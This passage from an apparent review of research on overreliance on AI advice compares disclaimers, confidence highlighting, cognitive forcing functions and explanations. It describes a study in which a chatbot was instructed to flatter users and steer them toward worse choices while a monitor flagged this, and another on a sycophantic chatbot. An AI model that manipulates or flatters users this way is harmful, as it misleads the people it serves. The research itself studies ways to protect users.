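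A second model can supply the signal instead. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a model highlights the facts it uses, and raises the concern that these highlights could fool users into accepting wrong answers. Another model therefore rated each highlight as low, medium or high confidence. It gave a low rating to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers, more than twice the share in right answers, but still rated more than four in five highlights in wrong answers medium or high.

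### What users read into a score

A good signal also has to mean the same thing to the user as to the designer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had checked its own answer ("you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that"). Several switched between meanings during the interview.

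The same researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot correctly or incorrectly answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most versions carried a confidence indicator, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or source icons. Confidence was set high or low regardless of whether the answer was right, so the experiment tested whether people respond to confidence signals, not whether accurate signals help them.

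The confidence signal changed people's ratings only slightly. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 when the signal showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong answers at 3.62, so a signal unrelated to the truth affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The signal had a similar effect on ratings of right and wrong answers. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, although trust fell more among those who had seen high confidence. Each participant judged one screenshot and had no decision to make, so these ratings may overstate or understate how a label affects someone who needs an answer.

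### Disclaimer, highlighting and implicit answer

Bo and colleagues compared how people acted on three remedies. They recruited 400 people online and dropped three who failed attention checks. Participants answered two hard logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas and jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered before and after reading advice that GPT-4o had written in advance, and earned a small bonus for correct answers.

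The control group saw the plain advice, which gave an answer and an explanation. The other three groups saw altered versions:

- The disclaimer group saw the same advice followed by a fixed sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- The highlighting group saw uncertain tokens in red or pink, with a reminder of what the colours meant but not of how the researchers had computed them.
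- The implicit-answer group saw the reasoning without the answer. On the LSAT, GPT-4o argued for an option without naming it, and for the jars the researchers removed the last step of the calculation. This is less a reliability display than a cognitive forcing function, since readers have to work out the recommendation themselves.

People either follow advice on a multiple-choice question or they don't, but they can move an estimate part of the way towards it. For the jars, the researchers therefore used the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 300, reads a suggestion of 500 and settles on 400 has a weight of 0.5. The table uses three cutoffs for reliance, which are weights above 0.01 (almost any movement), 0.5 (more than halfway) and 0.99 (nearly full adoption). An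 asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the control group.

| Task and measure | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT: RLR | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| LSAT: RSR | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62* | 0.63* |
| LSAT: ARR | 1.17 | 1.62* | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Jars, above 0.01: RLR | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.67* |
| Jars, above 0.01: RSR | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.43* |
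| Jars, above 0.01: ARR | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| Jars, above 0.5: RLR | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Jars, above 0.5: RSR | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.55* |
| Jars, above 0.5: ARR | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| Jars, above 0.99: RLR | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30* | 0.34 |
| Jars, above 0.99: RSR | 0.68 | 0.79* | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Jars, above 0.99: ARR | 1.45 | 1.91 | 1.34 | 1.03 |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio, and only on the LSAT. People who saw it accepted wrong advice 44% of the time, compared with 56% in the control group, and accepted right advice slightly more often. Those who took bad advice also gained less confidence than those who took good advice, which did not happen in any other group. But the result is fragile, because neither change in acceptance was significant on its own. The ratio's p-value was 0.04, and one of the table's twelve such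 comparisons could easily reach that level by chance.

Highlighting and implicit answers cut acceptance of wrong LSAT advice further, to 38% and 37%. They also appeared to reduce acceptance of right advice, although those drops were not significant. If these estimates are right, highlighting prevented 18 acceptances per 100 cases of wrong advice and 14 per 100 cases of right advice. It would then prevent more bad acceptances than good ones only if the AI were wrong in at least 44% of its disagreements with the user. The AI would have to be wrong even more often for highlighting to improve accuracy, because people who reject wrong advice keep their own answer, which may also be wrong. Participants had answered only 36% of the LSAT questions correctly before seeing advice. None of the remedies significantly changed final accuracy, which averaged 46%. Participants would have reached 62% if they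 had sided with the right party in every disagreement.

In the jar task, hiding the answer removed discernment at the middle threshold, as people moved more than halfway towards good and bad advice equally often (45% of the time). Bo and colleagues suggest that many did not think the missing sum was worth working out. Highlighting made people less willing to adopt advice in full, even when it was good. Highlighted advice also took longer to read than plain advice, and highlighting was the only remedy that lowered ratings of the advice's accuracy, its helpfulness and the confidence it gave.

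### Warnings that never change

The simplest display, a fixed disclaimer, did best, which is odd because it contains no information about the reply above it. The disclaimer also doesn't change how often the assistant is right, so any gain in discernment must come from what readers do after they see it, such as rereading the argument.

The warning's effect depends on users still noticing it. Participants saw the sentence four times in a study that took about ten minutes, but regular users of a chatbot may see it thousands of times. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually turn out to be unfounded. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) adds that this is a particular problem for AI systems because the same standard disclaimer appears under many kinds of response. Bo and colleagues suggest varying the wording or showing the warning only where errors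 are especially frequent. The second option would make the warning informative, but it would again require an accurate way to tell when errors are frequent.

People may also take in a warning and follow the advice anyway. In an experiment reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with and flatter its users. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. A banner that disclosed only that the system was an AI had no detectable effect on how people viewed it. Two stronger banners, one about the sycophancy and one that also mentioned its possible impact, lowered ratings of qualities such as objectivity. But the banners had little effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice.

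If users had been deferring to the chatbot, they should have followed it less when their opinion of it fell. Persuasion explains the pattern better, since what the chatbot wrote was the same under every banner. The evidence is not decisive, because the changes in opinion were small (about a seventh of a standard deviation for perceived quality), and an equally small fall in influence might be hard to detect.

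### Displays that point to a particular doubt

Highlighting has worked well in one setting. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between two cars by comparing the ratio of cargo space to length. In a first experiment, they randomly assigned 90 people to a search tool built on GPT-3.5 or an ordinary search engine. On the last question, the AI tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. Only 47% of its users chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using the search engine.

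The second experiment gave 120 people an AI search tool built on GPT-3, a model that made its token probabilities available. One group saw measurements with a probability of 50% or less in red, a second group also saw the other measurements in green, and a control group saw no colours. On the question where the tool tended to err, accuracy was 26% without highlighting, 53% with red only and 58% with both colours. On the two routine questions accuracy was high in all groups, so the colours did not make users less accurate there.

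Participants used the colours to decide when to ask again, not to reject answers outright. Among those with highlighting who put the whole comparison into their first query, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up on the second question, where the answer was usually right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third, where it was often wrong. In the control group, 2 of 19 followed up on each question. The experimenters had made this strategy effective by choosing an error that the model tended to make with low probability, so the red highlighting fell on the error, and by supplying the tool with correct measurements for every query except the first one on the last question. A second query therefore took little effort and usually gave the right answer.

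Villavicencio and colleagues tested displays under less favourable conditions. They gave 192 people, most of them with university degrees, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram of the argument with a score for each step, shading on individual words, or no display. The researchers did not correct the scores, which were therefore as overconfident as those of ordinary systems. Participants could follow links or search the web before they decided.

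| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Word shading significantly raised overall agreement, by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues think such detailed cues reassure people about specific parts of an answer. Perhaps a reader who sees a few red words infers that the others are reliable. People who saw the diagram clicked links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and ran fewer searches. They seem to have treated the scores as a check the system had already done. A single score only made people less sure of their own final answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, though with 48 people in each group the study could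 have missed a modest effect.

The contrast with the car study suggests that a highlight helps when it marks the actual error and the user can easily find the right answer. Some users in the medical study tried to check, and one said that a score of around 50% meant they "had to really dig", but many who checked still missed the error. This study and the one by Bo and colleagues both used models from 2024. If newer models make fewer mistakes, any general scepticism that a display causes will do users more harm.

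### Saying "I'm not sure"

A chatbot can also express doubt in the wording of its reply. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine based on an LLM. When its replies began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less, had less confidence in it and answered more accurately. Villavicencio and colleagues' summary of the study says that an impersonal version ("there is an uncertainty, but") did less to reduce reliance on wrong answers. *U-Lens* (2026) suggests that hedges may work because they resemble the way people talk, so users may grasp them intuitively. But users of a long reply must still decide which of several doubts matters and what to do about it.

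The gain in accuracy makes this one of the more encouraging results for displays. But ordinary chatbots would have to hedge when their answers are more likely to be wrong, and *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically fail to represent their uncertainty. If they hedged every reply, the hedges would amount to a disclaimer, and users could tire of them in the same way.

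### When the user finds the reason convincing

Most of these displays show users how accurate the AI is in general or how uncertain it is, and Ruth can use that information directly. If a reply has a calibrated score of 40%, it has a 40% chance of being right, and she has no other evidence to weigh against the score. Tom, however, finds the argument convincing, so he can reasonably think he has evidence about this particular reply that the score doesn't reflect.

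Whether Tom is right depends on how often wrong answers convince him. Suppose 90% of right answers convince him. If only 10% of wrong answers do, a right answer is nine times as likely to convince him as a wrong one. A score of 40% means odds of 2 to 3 that the answer is right. Being convinced multiplies those odds by nine, which gives 6 to 1, or 86%, so Tom should keep the answer despite the low score. If 60% of wrong answers convince him, a right answer is only one and a half times as likely to convince him as a wrong one. The odds become 1 to 1, or 50%, and he should check the answer.

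Tom can therefore understand and believe a low score and still accept the wrong price, because he overrates his ability to spot a bad argument. He also needs to know how often he falls for wrong answers, and none of the displays in these experiments showed users that.

A display could still help Tom indirectly by prompting him to recheck the argument. On the LSAT, the control group and the disclaimer group both read GPT-4o's explanation, so the disclaimer's apparent benefit arose among people who had seen reasons. In the screenshot study by Warren and colleagues, the wrong physics answer included a derivation that multiplied force by mass instead of dividing. The effect of a low-confidence signal did not differ significantly between this answer and the plant-care tips. Neither study recorded whether readers found the reasons convincing, so neither can show that a display changes the mind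 of someone like Tom.

The coat example suits this indirect route because Tom can do the sum that exposes the mistake in a few seconds. Red highlighting on "cancel" would make him more likely to do it. But the model may have given that word a high probability, and Tom would then see a sentence with no highlighting and feel surer than before.

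## Making users think before they accept an answer

A cognitive forcing function makes users think before they can accept an answer. It needs no signal about whether the answer is right, so it avoids the problem of misplaced highlighting. Ruth can no longer copy "unchanged" into her notes as soon as it appears, and she can compare it with whatever she works out in the meantime.

Forcing functions come from medicine, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted them to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They cite evidence that many diagnostic errors come from bias and faulty synthesis of information rather than gaps in knowledge. Training can teach clinicians about such biases in advance, whereas a forcing function interrupts them while they are deciding. It may be a checklist, a pause before settling on a diagnosis (a "diagnostic time-out"), or a requirement to rule out an alternative explicitly.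 In the studies the paper cites, such interruptions improved diagnostic accuracy more than teaching did.

The argument for using them with AI rests on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues propose that people rarely analyse each AI recommendation. Instead, they form a general opinion of the AI's competence and apply it to later recommendations, which describes Ruth well.

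### Four ways to delay acceptance

One method makes users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues expected that people whose answer differed from the AI's would be curious about why and would read the explanation more carefully. This depends on the two answers differing. If Ruth does the sum and writes "4% lower", the assistant's "unchanged" should make her pause. If she writes the first thing that comes to mind, it may well be "unchanged", and the assistant's reply will look like confirmation.

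A second form makes users wait. During the delay, they may form a guess and then check whether the AI's explanation supports it. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) summarises earlier research in which very short waits rushed people into errors and moderate ones helped them keep control. But a timer ends the wait whether or not the user has thought about the task. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) notes that most designs end the friction at a fixed point, as a timer does, and it explores a writing tool in which users unlock the chatbot by engaging with the task.

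In the third form, the AI's answer stays hidden until the user asks for it. Buçinca and colleagues considered this a light form of forcing, on the theory that people engage more with an explanation they have requested. It seems a poor fit for chatbots, whose users have already requested every answer. Ruth, for example, asked about the price but still did not read the reason.

The fourth form withholds part of the AI's response so that users have to complete the reasoning themselves. Bo and colleagues tested one version, implicit answers, which give the reasoning but no conclusion. Another is partial explanations, which show only some of the AI's solution.

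All four make deferring less convenient, so *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats forcing functions as a way to change how much effort a decision takes the user.

### Choosing what to take off the plate

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three forms on a system that predates today's chatbots. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. Participants picked each ingredient from a menu of about ten. The researchers scripted a simulated AI to identify the right ingredient to remove on 75% of the questions. On the other 25%, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible substitutes, with estimates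 of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour.

The analysis covers 199 people. Each worked with two designs and answered twelve scored questions with each, three of which came with wrong advice. Some people had no AI. Two simple designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, and one of them added a confidence percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. The forcing designs had people answer first and then let them revise, made them wait 30 seconds for the AI, or had them click a button to see its suggestion.

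| Outcome | No AI | Simple explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI suggested, AI wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Got both removal and best substitute right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got both removal and best substitute right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

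Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points when people chose which ingredient to remove. For the whole decision, including the substitute, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. Forcing also fell well short of undoing the harm of wrong advice, since on questions where the AI was wrong, people with no AI chose the right ingredient almost twice as often as people in the forcing designs. There were no reliable differences among the three forcing designs, or between the two simple ones, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one form to another.

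The table allows a rough estimate of how often people accepted right advice. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so people with simple explanations must have chosen the right ingredient on about 72% of those, and people with forcing on about 67%. Forcing then cut acceptance of wrong advice from 64% to 48% and acceptance of right advice from 72% to 67%. This improved discernment, raising the ratio of right to wrong acceptances from about 1.1 to 1.4. (This is not quite the ARR, because it includes people who would have chosen the same ingredient without any advice.) The estimates come from rounded averages, so the true loss on right advice could easily be zero or twice as large.

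If the loss is real, it explains why forcing did not raise scores over all questions. Forcing raised scores by 19 points where the AI was wrong, but that was only a quarter of the questions, and the five-point loss on the others almost cancelled the gain. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was wrong on only 5% of questions, those with simple explanations would choose the right ingredient about 69% of the time, and those with forcing about 65%. A designer would then have reason to use forcing only where wrong answers are common or unusually harmful.

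Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off in which people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average ratings only partly support this. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64), and this was the only reliable difference. Trust (3.72 against 3.91) and the wish to use the system frequently (3.62 against 3.78) were slightly lower with forcing, and ratings of difficulty were almost identical. The trade-off is clearer when individuals are compared, since people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when its advice was wrong.

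### People who enjoy thinking

Because an interface can make people wait without making them think, Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition with a four-item questionnaire and analysed high and low scorers separately. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers. Only the gain among high scorers was statistically significant.

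On choosing the ingredient to remove, though, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. Forcing may have led everyone to look at the plate again, while persistence may have mattered more for the harder problem of finding the best substitute. The claim that forcing mainly benefits people who like thinking is therefore weaker than the headline finding suggests. It is still fair to worry that forcing could widen the gap between the groups, since high scorers already did much better with simple explanations (44% of decisions fully correct, against 25%). *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes earlier work in which high scorers also benefited more from seeing explanations without recommendations.

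### Where forcing did less or nothing

Later experiments have been less favourable. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). According to the summary by Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with showing no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more. If the effort of working out the missing steps had been what protected people, the partial solution should have worked better. Perhaps hiding part of the solution sometimes hid the step where the AI had gone wrong.

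Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) studied decisions about mental health emergencies made with a biased AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that three forcing interventions, tested on 373 participants, did not reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced into judgments of violence risk. The interventions failed most clearly among people low in need for cognition, which fits the earlier pattern. The task may matter as much as the people. Looking again at a photograph of a meal can reveal the potatoes that the AI missed, but thinking longer about whether a patient will become violent offers no comparable way to discover that the advice was wrong.

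An earlier experiment on a related problem, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, changed the advice instead of slowing people down. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often in emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a description of the situation and recommended nothing, the bias did not appear. Removing the recommendation may therefore work where delaying it doesn't, although this comparison is between two different experiments.

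Forcing could even backfire. *Who Does What?* refers to research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and to alert fatigue among physicians.

### Friction in conversations with chatbots

Forcing is harder to design for chatbots because a conversation may contain dozens of replies, most of them harmless. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tried to interrupt people only at the replies that mattered. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot built on GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to manipulate users at fixed points. For example, it flattered them, or described one hotel warmly and another in a single flat sentence. The favoured hotel had lower ratings and a higher price, and participants could look both up.

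In some conditions, a separate program monitored the chat, and an animated dog barked and showed a prompt when the program detected manipulation. One group could dismiss the prompt, while another had to write a reply to it before continuing. The researchers predicted that the written reply would protect people most. Without monitoring, people went along with the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. The dismissable prompt reduced this to 53.7%, a significant drop. The rate with the compulsory reply was 63.0%, which did not differ reliably from either of the other rates.

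The experiment had 30 people in each group, too few to show that writing a reply did harm, but it weakens the assumption that more effort gives more protection. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that composing a reply may have distracted people from the chatbot's message, or that people used the reply to justify what they already meant to do. Most of the decisions had no right answer, and the analysis did not measure whether people became less willing to take good suggestions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people told good suggestions from bad ones.

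Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested chatbots that add friction to every exchange. Their 24 participants wrote short paragraphs with six such chatbots, with an ordinary chatbot, and with no AI. One version required users to draft a tentative response before the model replied. In another, they slid a timer to see the model's text for 15 seconds at a time. A third answered only with questions.

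All six increased workload and writing time, and people took longer with any of them than when they wrote alone. The added effort did not always go into the task. One participant reported being occupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" when the text disappeared, and another met a 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters. Participants did feel more ownership of what they wrote with every modified chatbot. Chen and Gero did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers, so their study is evidence about the burden of forcing and how people get around it, but not about how well forcing prevents overreliance.

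### Thinking first and still being convinced

Forcing should interrupt deference, but the user eventually sees the AI's answer and reasons, which could still persuade them. In the meal experiment those reasons were a list and a few numbers, so there was little to persuade anyone, and a second look at the photograph could expose the mistake. A second look would not help Tom in the coat example. If the interface made him commit to an answer first, he would write "unchanged" for the same reason the assistant gives.

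*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) identifies a limitation that makes this worse. With forcing functions, users still get an explanation of only the machine's decision and no information about the alternatives, so those who engage with the explanation are considering the case for one answer.

Forcing might even move people from deferring to being persuaded. In the terms of Petty and his colleagues, it pushes readers from the peripheral route towards the central one, where the apparent quality of the arguments matters more. If Ruth had to stop and read the assistant's reason, she might find it as convincing as Tom does. She would then accept the same wrong price and might now defend it if someone corrected her.

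The best evidence on this point comes from experiments by Jones and colleagues, though these were not designed to test forcing users to think first. All participants recorded an answer before taking advice, yet after talking to the AI, many students still gave up correct answers they had been almost certain of. So a persuasive wrong argument can still work on people who commit to an answer first. It is unknown whether committing first makes such arguments less effective, because the experiments had no group that took advice without committing.

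None of these experiments separates deference from persuasion. Buçinca and colleagues varied the forcing but gave the same explanation in every design, while Jones and colleagues varied the reasons but made everyone answer first. A new experiment could vary both. Some people would have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's and others would not, and within each group some would see only the AI's answer and others would also see a convincing argument for it. If forcing works only against deference, it should reduce acceptance of bare wrong answers much more than acceptance of well-argued ones. If it also makes people scrutinise arguments, acceptance of both should fall. The experiment would also need to include right answers, to show whether people had become better at telling right from wrong or just less willing to accept any answer.

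### Holding on to one's own answer

The commit-first form can make users stubborn. Someone who has written down an answer may anchor on it and adjust too little when better advice arrives. Buçinca and colleagues mention evidence that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts a person's first idea. If Tom commits to "unchanged" and the assistant correctly replies "4% lower", he may dismiss the reply as a mistake, which is underreliance.

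Two earlier results fit this worry. In the study by Bo and colleagues, people in the control group did not switch to correct LSAT advice in about a third of the cases where it differed from their own answer, although most first answers in the study were wrong. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who received no feedback rejected most of the correct one-line hints that contradicted them, but accepted most of the correct advice in conversations. People who have committed to an answer seem to resist advice that only states a different one, but yield to an argument, whether it is right or wrong. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so some of the resistance may not come from commitment.

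Seeing the AI's answer first creates an anchor too. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw the recommendation after deciding on their own than when they saw it before. Which anchor does more harm may depend on how much time people have, since thinking first is of little use to people who don't have time to finish. *Who Thinks First?* and Chen and Gero both summarise work by Zhi and colleagues (2026), which found that early access to an LLM helped people's critical thinking when time was short and could harm it when they had enough time.

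A more selective approach would add friction only where the user is likely to do better than the AI. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) describes a test in which people could click to see an LLM's answer, with an extra step only on topics where they outperformed the model. They clicked less often on those topics, but the paper acknowledges that people who know a topic well may ask for help less often anyway. The method also requires the designer to know in advance where each user outperforms the model, and there are fewer such topics as models improve.

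## Making a wrong answer easier to check

Designers can make an answer quicker to check instead of adding friction that slows people down before they accept it. This remedy rests on a third account of overreliance, in which users weigh the effort of checking an answer, called its verification cost, against what they expect to gain from checking, and accept the answer when checking doesn't seem worthwhile.

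The account applies to both Ruth and Tom. A sum that takes seconds would have corrected either of them, but they both skipped it because they didn't expect it to change anything.

### When a check is worth making

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) set out this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, drawing on research in behavioural economics about how people spend mental effort. They describe it in words, but a simple version in symbols needs four quantities:

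- p is how likely the user thinks it is that the answer is wrong.
- d is how likely the user thinks it is that a check would reveal the mistake, if there is one.
- L is the loss the user would suffer by accepting a wrong answer.
- C is the verification cost.

Checking pays when p × d × L > C. Otherwise the user accepts the answer.

Suppose that a wrong price in Ruth's notes would take her ten minutes to correct later, and that doing the sum takes 20 seconds and is sure to reveal a mistake. After a dozen answers without trouble, she puts the chance of an error at 1%. On average, the check would then save her 0.01 × 1 × 600 = 6 seconds, less than the 20 it takes. If a reliability display convinced her that the assistant gets four in ten such questions wrong, the expected saving would rise to 240 seconds and she would do the sum. With a forced wait of 30 seconds, checking would take no extra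 time because she could do the sum while she waits.

Before reading the reason, Tom might have put the chance of an error at 10%, which would make a check worth 60 seconds of his time. Once the reason persuades him, his estimate falls to 1% and the check is no longer worth making. A good-looking explanation can therefore stop a user from making a check they would otherwise have made.

Now suppose the assistant tells Ruth that two of her medicines are safe to take together. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the answer is wrong, and a mistake could be as bad for her as losing 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes. Reading the technical leaflet would take 20 minutes, but she would spot a mistake only 2% of the time. Reading it is therefore worth 0.05 × 0.02 × 6,000 = 6 minutes, less than the time it takes, even though the stakes are 600 times as high as with the coat. A 20-minute call to a pharmacist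 who would catch the mistake 95% of the time is worth 285 minutes. Ruth needs access to a better check more than she needs advice to read carefully. If no better check exists, she may do best not to act on the answer, an option that the inequality leaves out.

The account risks fitting every case, because whenever someone accepts a wrong answer, we can say afterwards that checking must have seemed not worth the effort. To test the account, experimenters have to change the effort or the benefit of checking and see whether people's behaviour changes as predicted.

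### A line through a wall

Vasconcelos and colleagues made wrong AI answers easier to check in five experiments with 731 participants. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI, which used no language model, suggested one. It was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone were in a pilot study. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw an explanation, usually a coloured line along the AI's route. When the suggestion was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so participants could check the answer by following the line.

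In the first experiment, with 340 people, the line made no difference to overreliance in small mazes of 10 by 10 squares. In medium mazes of 25 by 25, it may have reduced overreliance a little, but the difference could be chance. In large mazes of 50 by 50, it clearly reduced overreliance. An exploratory analysis found that it also raised accuracy in the large mazes, so people were not just rejecting more suggestions regardless of whether they were right.

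The account predicts this pattern because someone can solve a small maze about as quickly as they can check the line, but solving a large one takes much longer than checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. In those experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

A second experiment presented the same route in words, such as "left, left, up, right", which participants had to trace through the maze themselves. People accepted wrong suggestions more often with these directions than with the coloured line, and about as often as with no explanation. The directions contained the same error as the line, but finding it took more work. If people took the mere presence of an explanation as a cue to accept an answer, the directions should have raised overreliance above the level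 with no explanation, and they did not. However, a list of turns may not look enough like a reason to have that effect.

In a small third experiment, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, though they faced only about 45 in total. A system that can detect where its route crosses a wall could withhold the answer instead. The experiment shows that people reject answers they know to be wrong, but designers can rarely make errors this obvious.

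These three experiments don't show that people were weighing whether checking was worth the effort, because the line might simply have helped them notice errors. The fourth is a better test because it changed only the reward. All 114 participants solved large mazes, half of them for one cent per correct answer and half for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher.

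The fifth experiment partly answers the worry that the account can explain anything, because it measured the value of explanations separately from reliance. In it, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for mazes with an unexplained suggestion and earning fewer for mazes with an explained one. The computer adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find the amount at which people valued the two options equally. People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. They gave up the most credits for the explanations that had reduced overreliance most.

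Mazes are unusually easy to check because the line always showed the AI's mistake, and anyone can see a line cross a wall. A chatbot's explanation may not contain the chatbot's mistake in any form the reader can recognise.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied the kind of explanations that chatbots give. They first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. Its first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and participants submitted the wrong answer in nine of them. The researchers then had them try the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. More text from the same model was a poor check, as the final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases.

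Sources helped more. Across both rounds, participants reached a right answer despite a wrong reply 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. For one question, participants had to work out how many grains of rice go on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant found this out only by looking at the sources.

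In the main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot study got right. They prepared Theta's replies in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. Half of the replies were wrong. Each reply gave the answer alone or with an explanation, three clickable links, or both. Participants could open the links but not search the web. The table gives the share who agreed with Theta's answer.

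| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the wrong answers to these questions seemed more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both. Links increased agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. Links therefore improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but only from worse than chance to slightly better than chance.

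Participants rated how well each reply justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave replies with an explanation but no links 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so the explanations barely helped them tell which answers were wrong. When the answer was wrong, adding an explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. This is what the account predicts if an explanation lowers the user's estimate of p without making the answer easier to check.

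Links protected people only partly. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. The researchers chose the three links at random from those that Perplexity supplied, so the fact a participant needed may have been several paragraphs down or missing. People who open links probably also differ from those who don't, so reading the sources may not explain the whole gap.

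Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and some treated the presence of links as a cue that an answer was reliable. One wrote that answers with sources felt "more credible", and 29 reported rejecting answers because they had no sources. Relying on this cue did little harm here because the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues note that chatbots sometimes cite sources that don't support the answer or don't exist, and in those cases the same cue would mislead users.

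The best format depends on how accurate the AI is. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when replies had links alone, but they accepted the most right answers when replies had both links and an explanation. At the rates in the table, links alone lead to better decisions only if the AI is wrong on more than about 43% of questions. If it is wrong on 10%, people would answer about 74% of questions correctly with both, and 69% with links alone. This assumes that people would react to a more accurate AI in the same way, which Kim and colleagues did not test.

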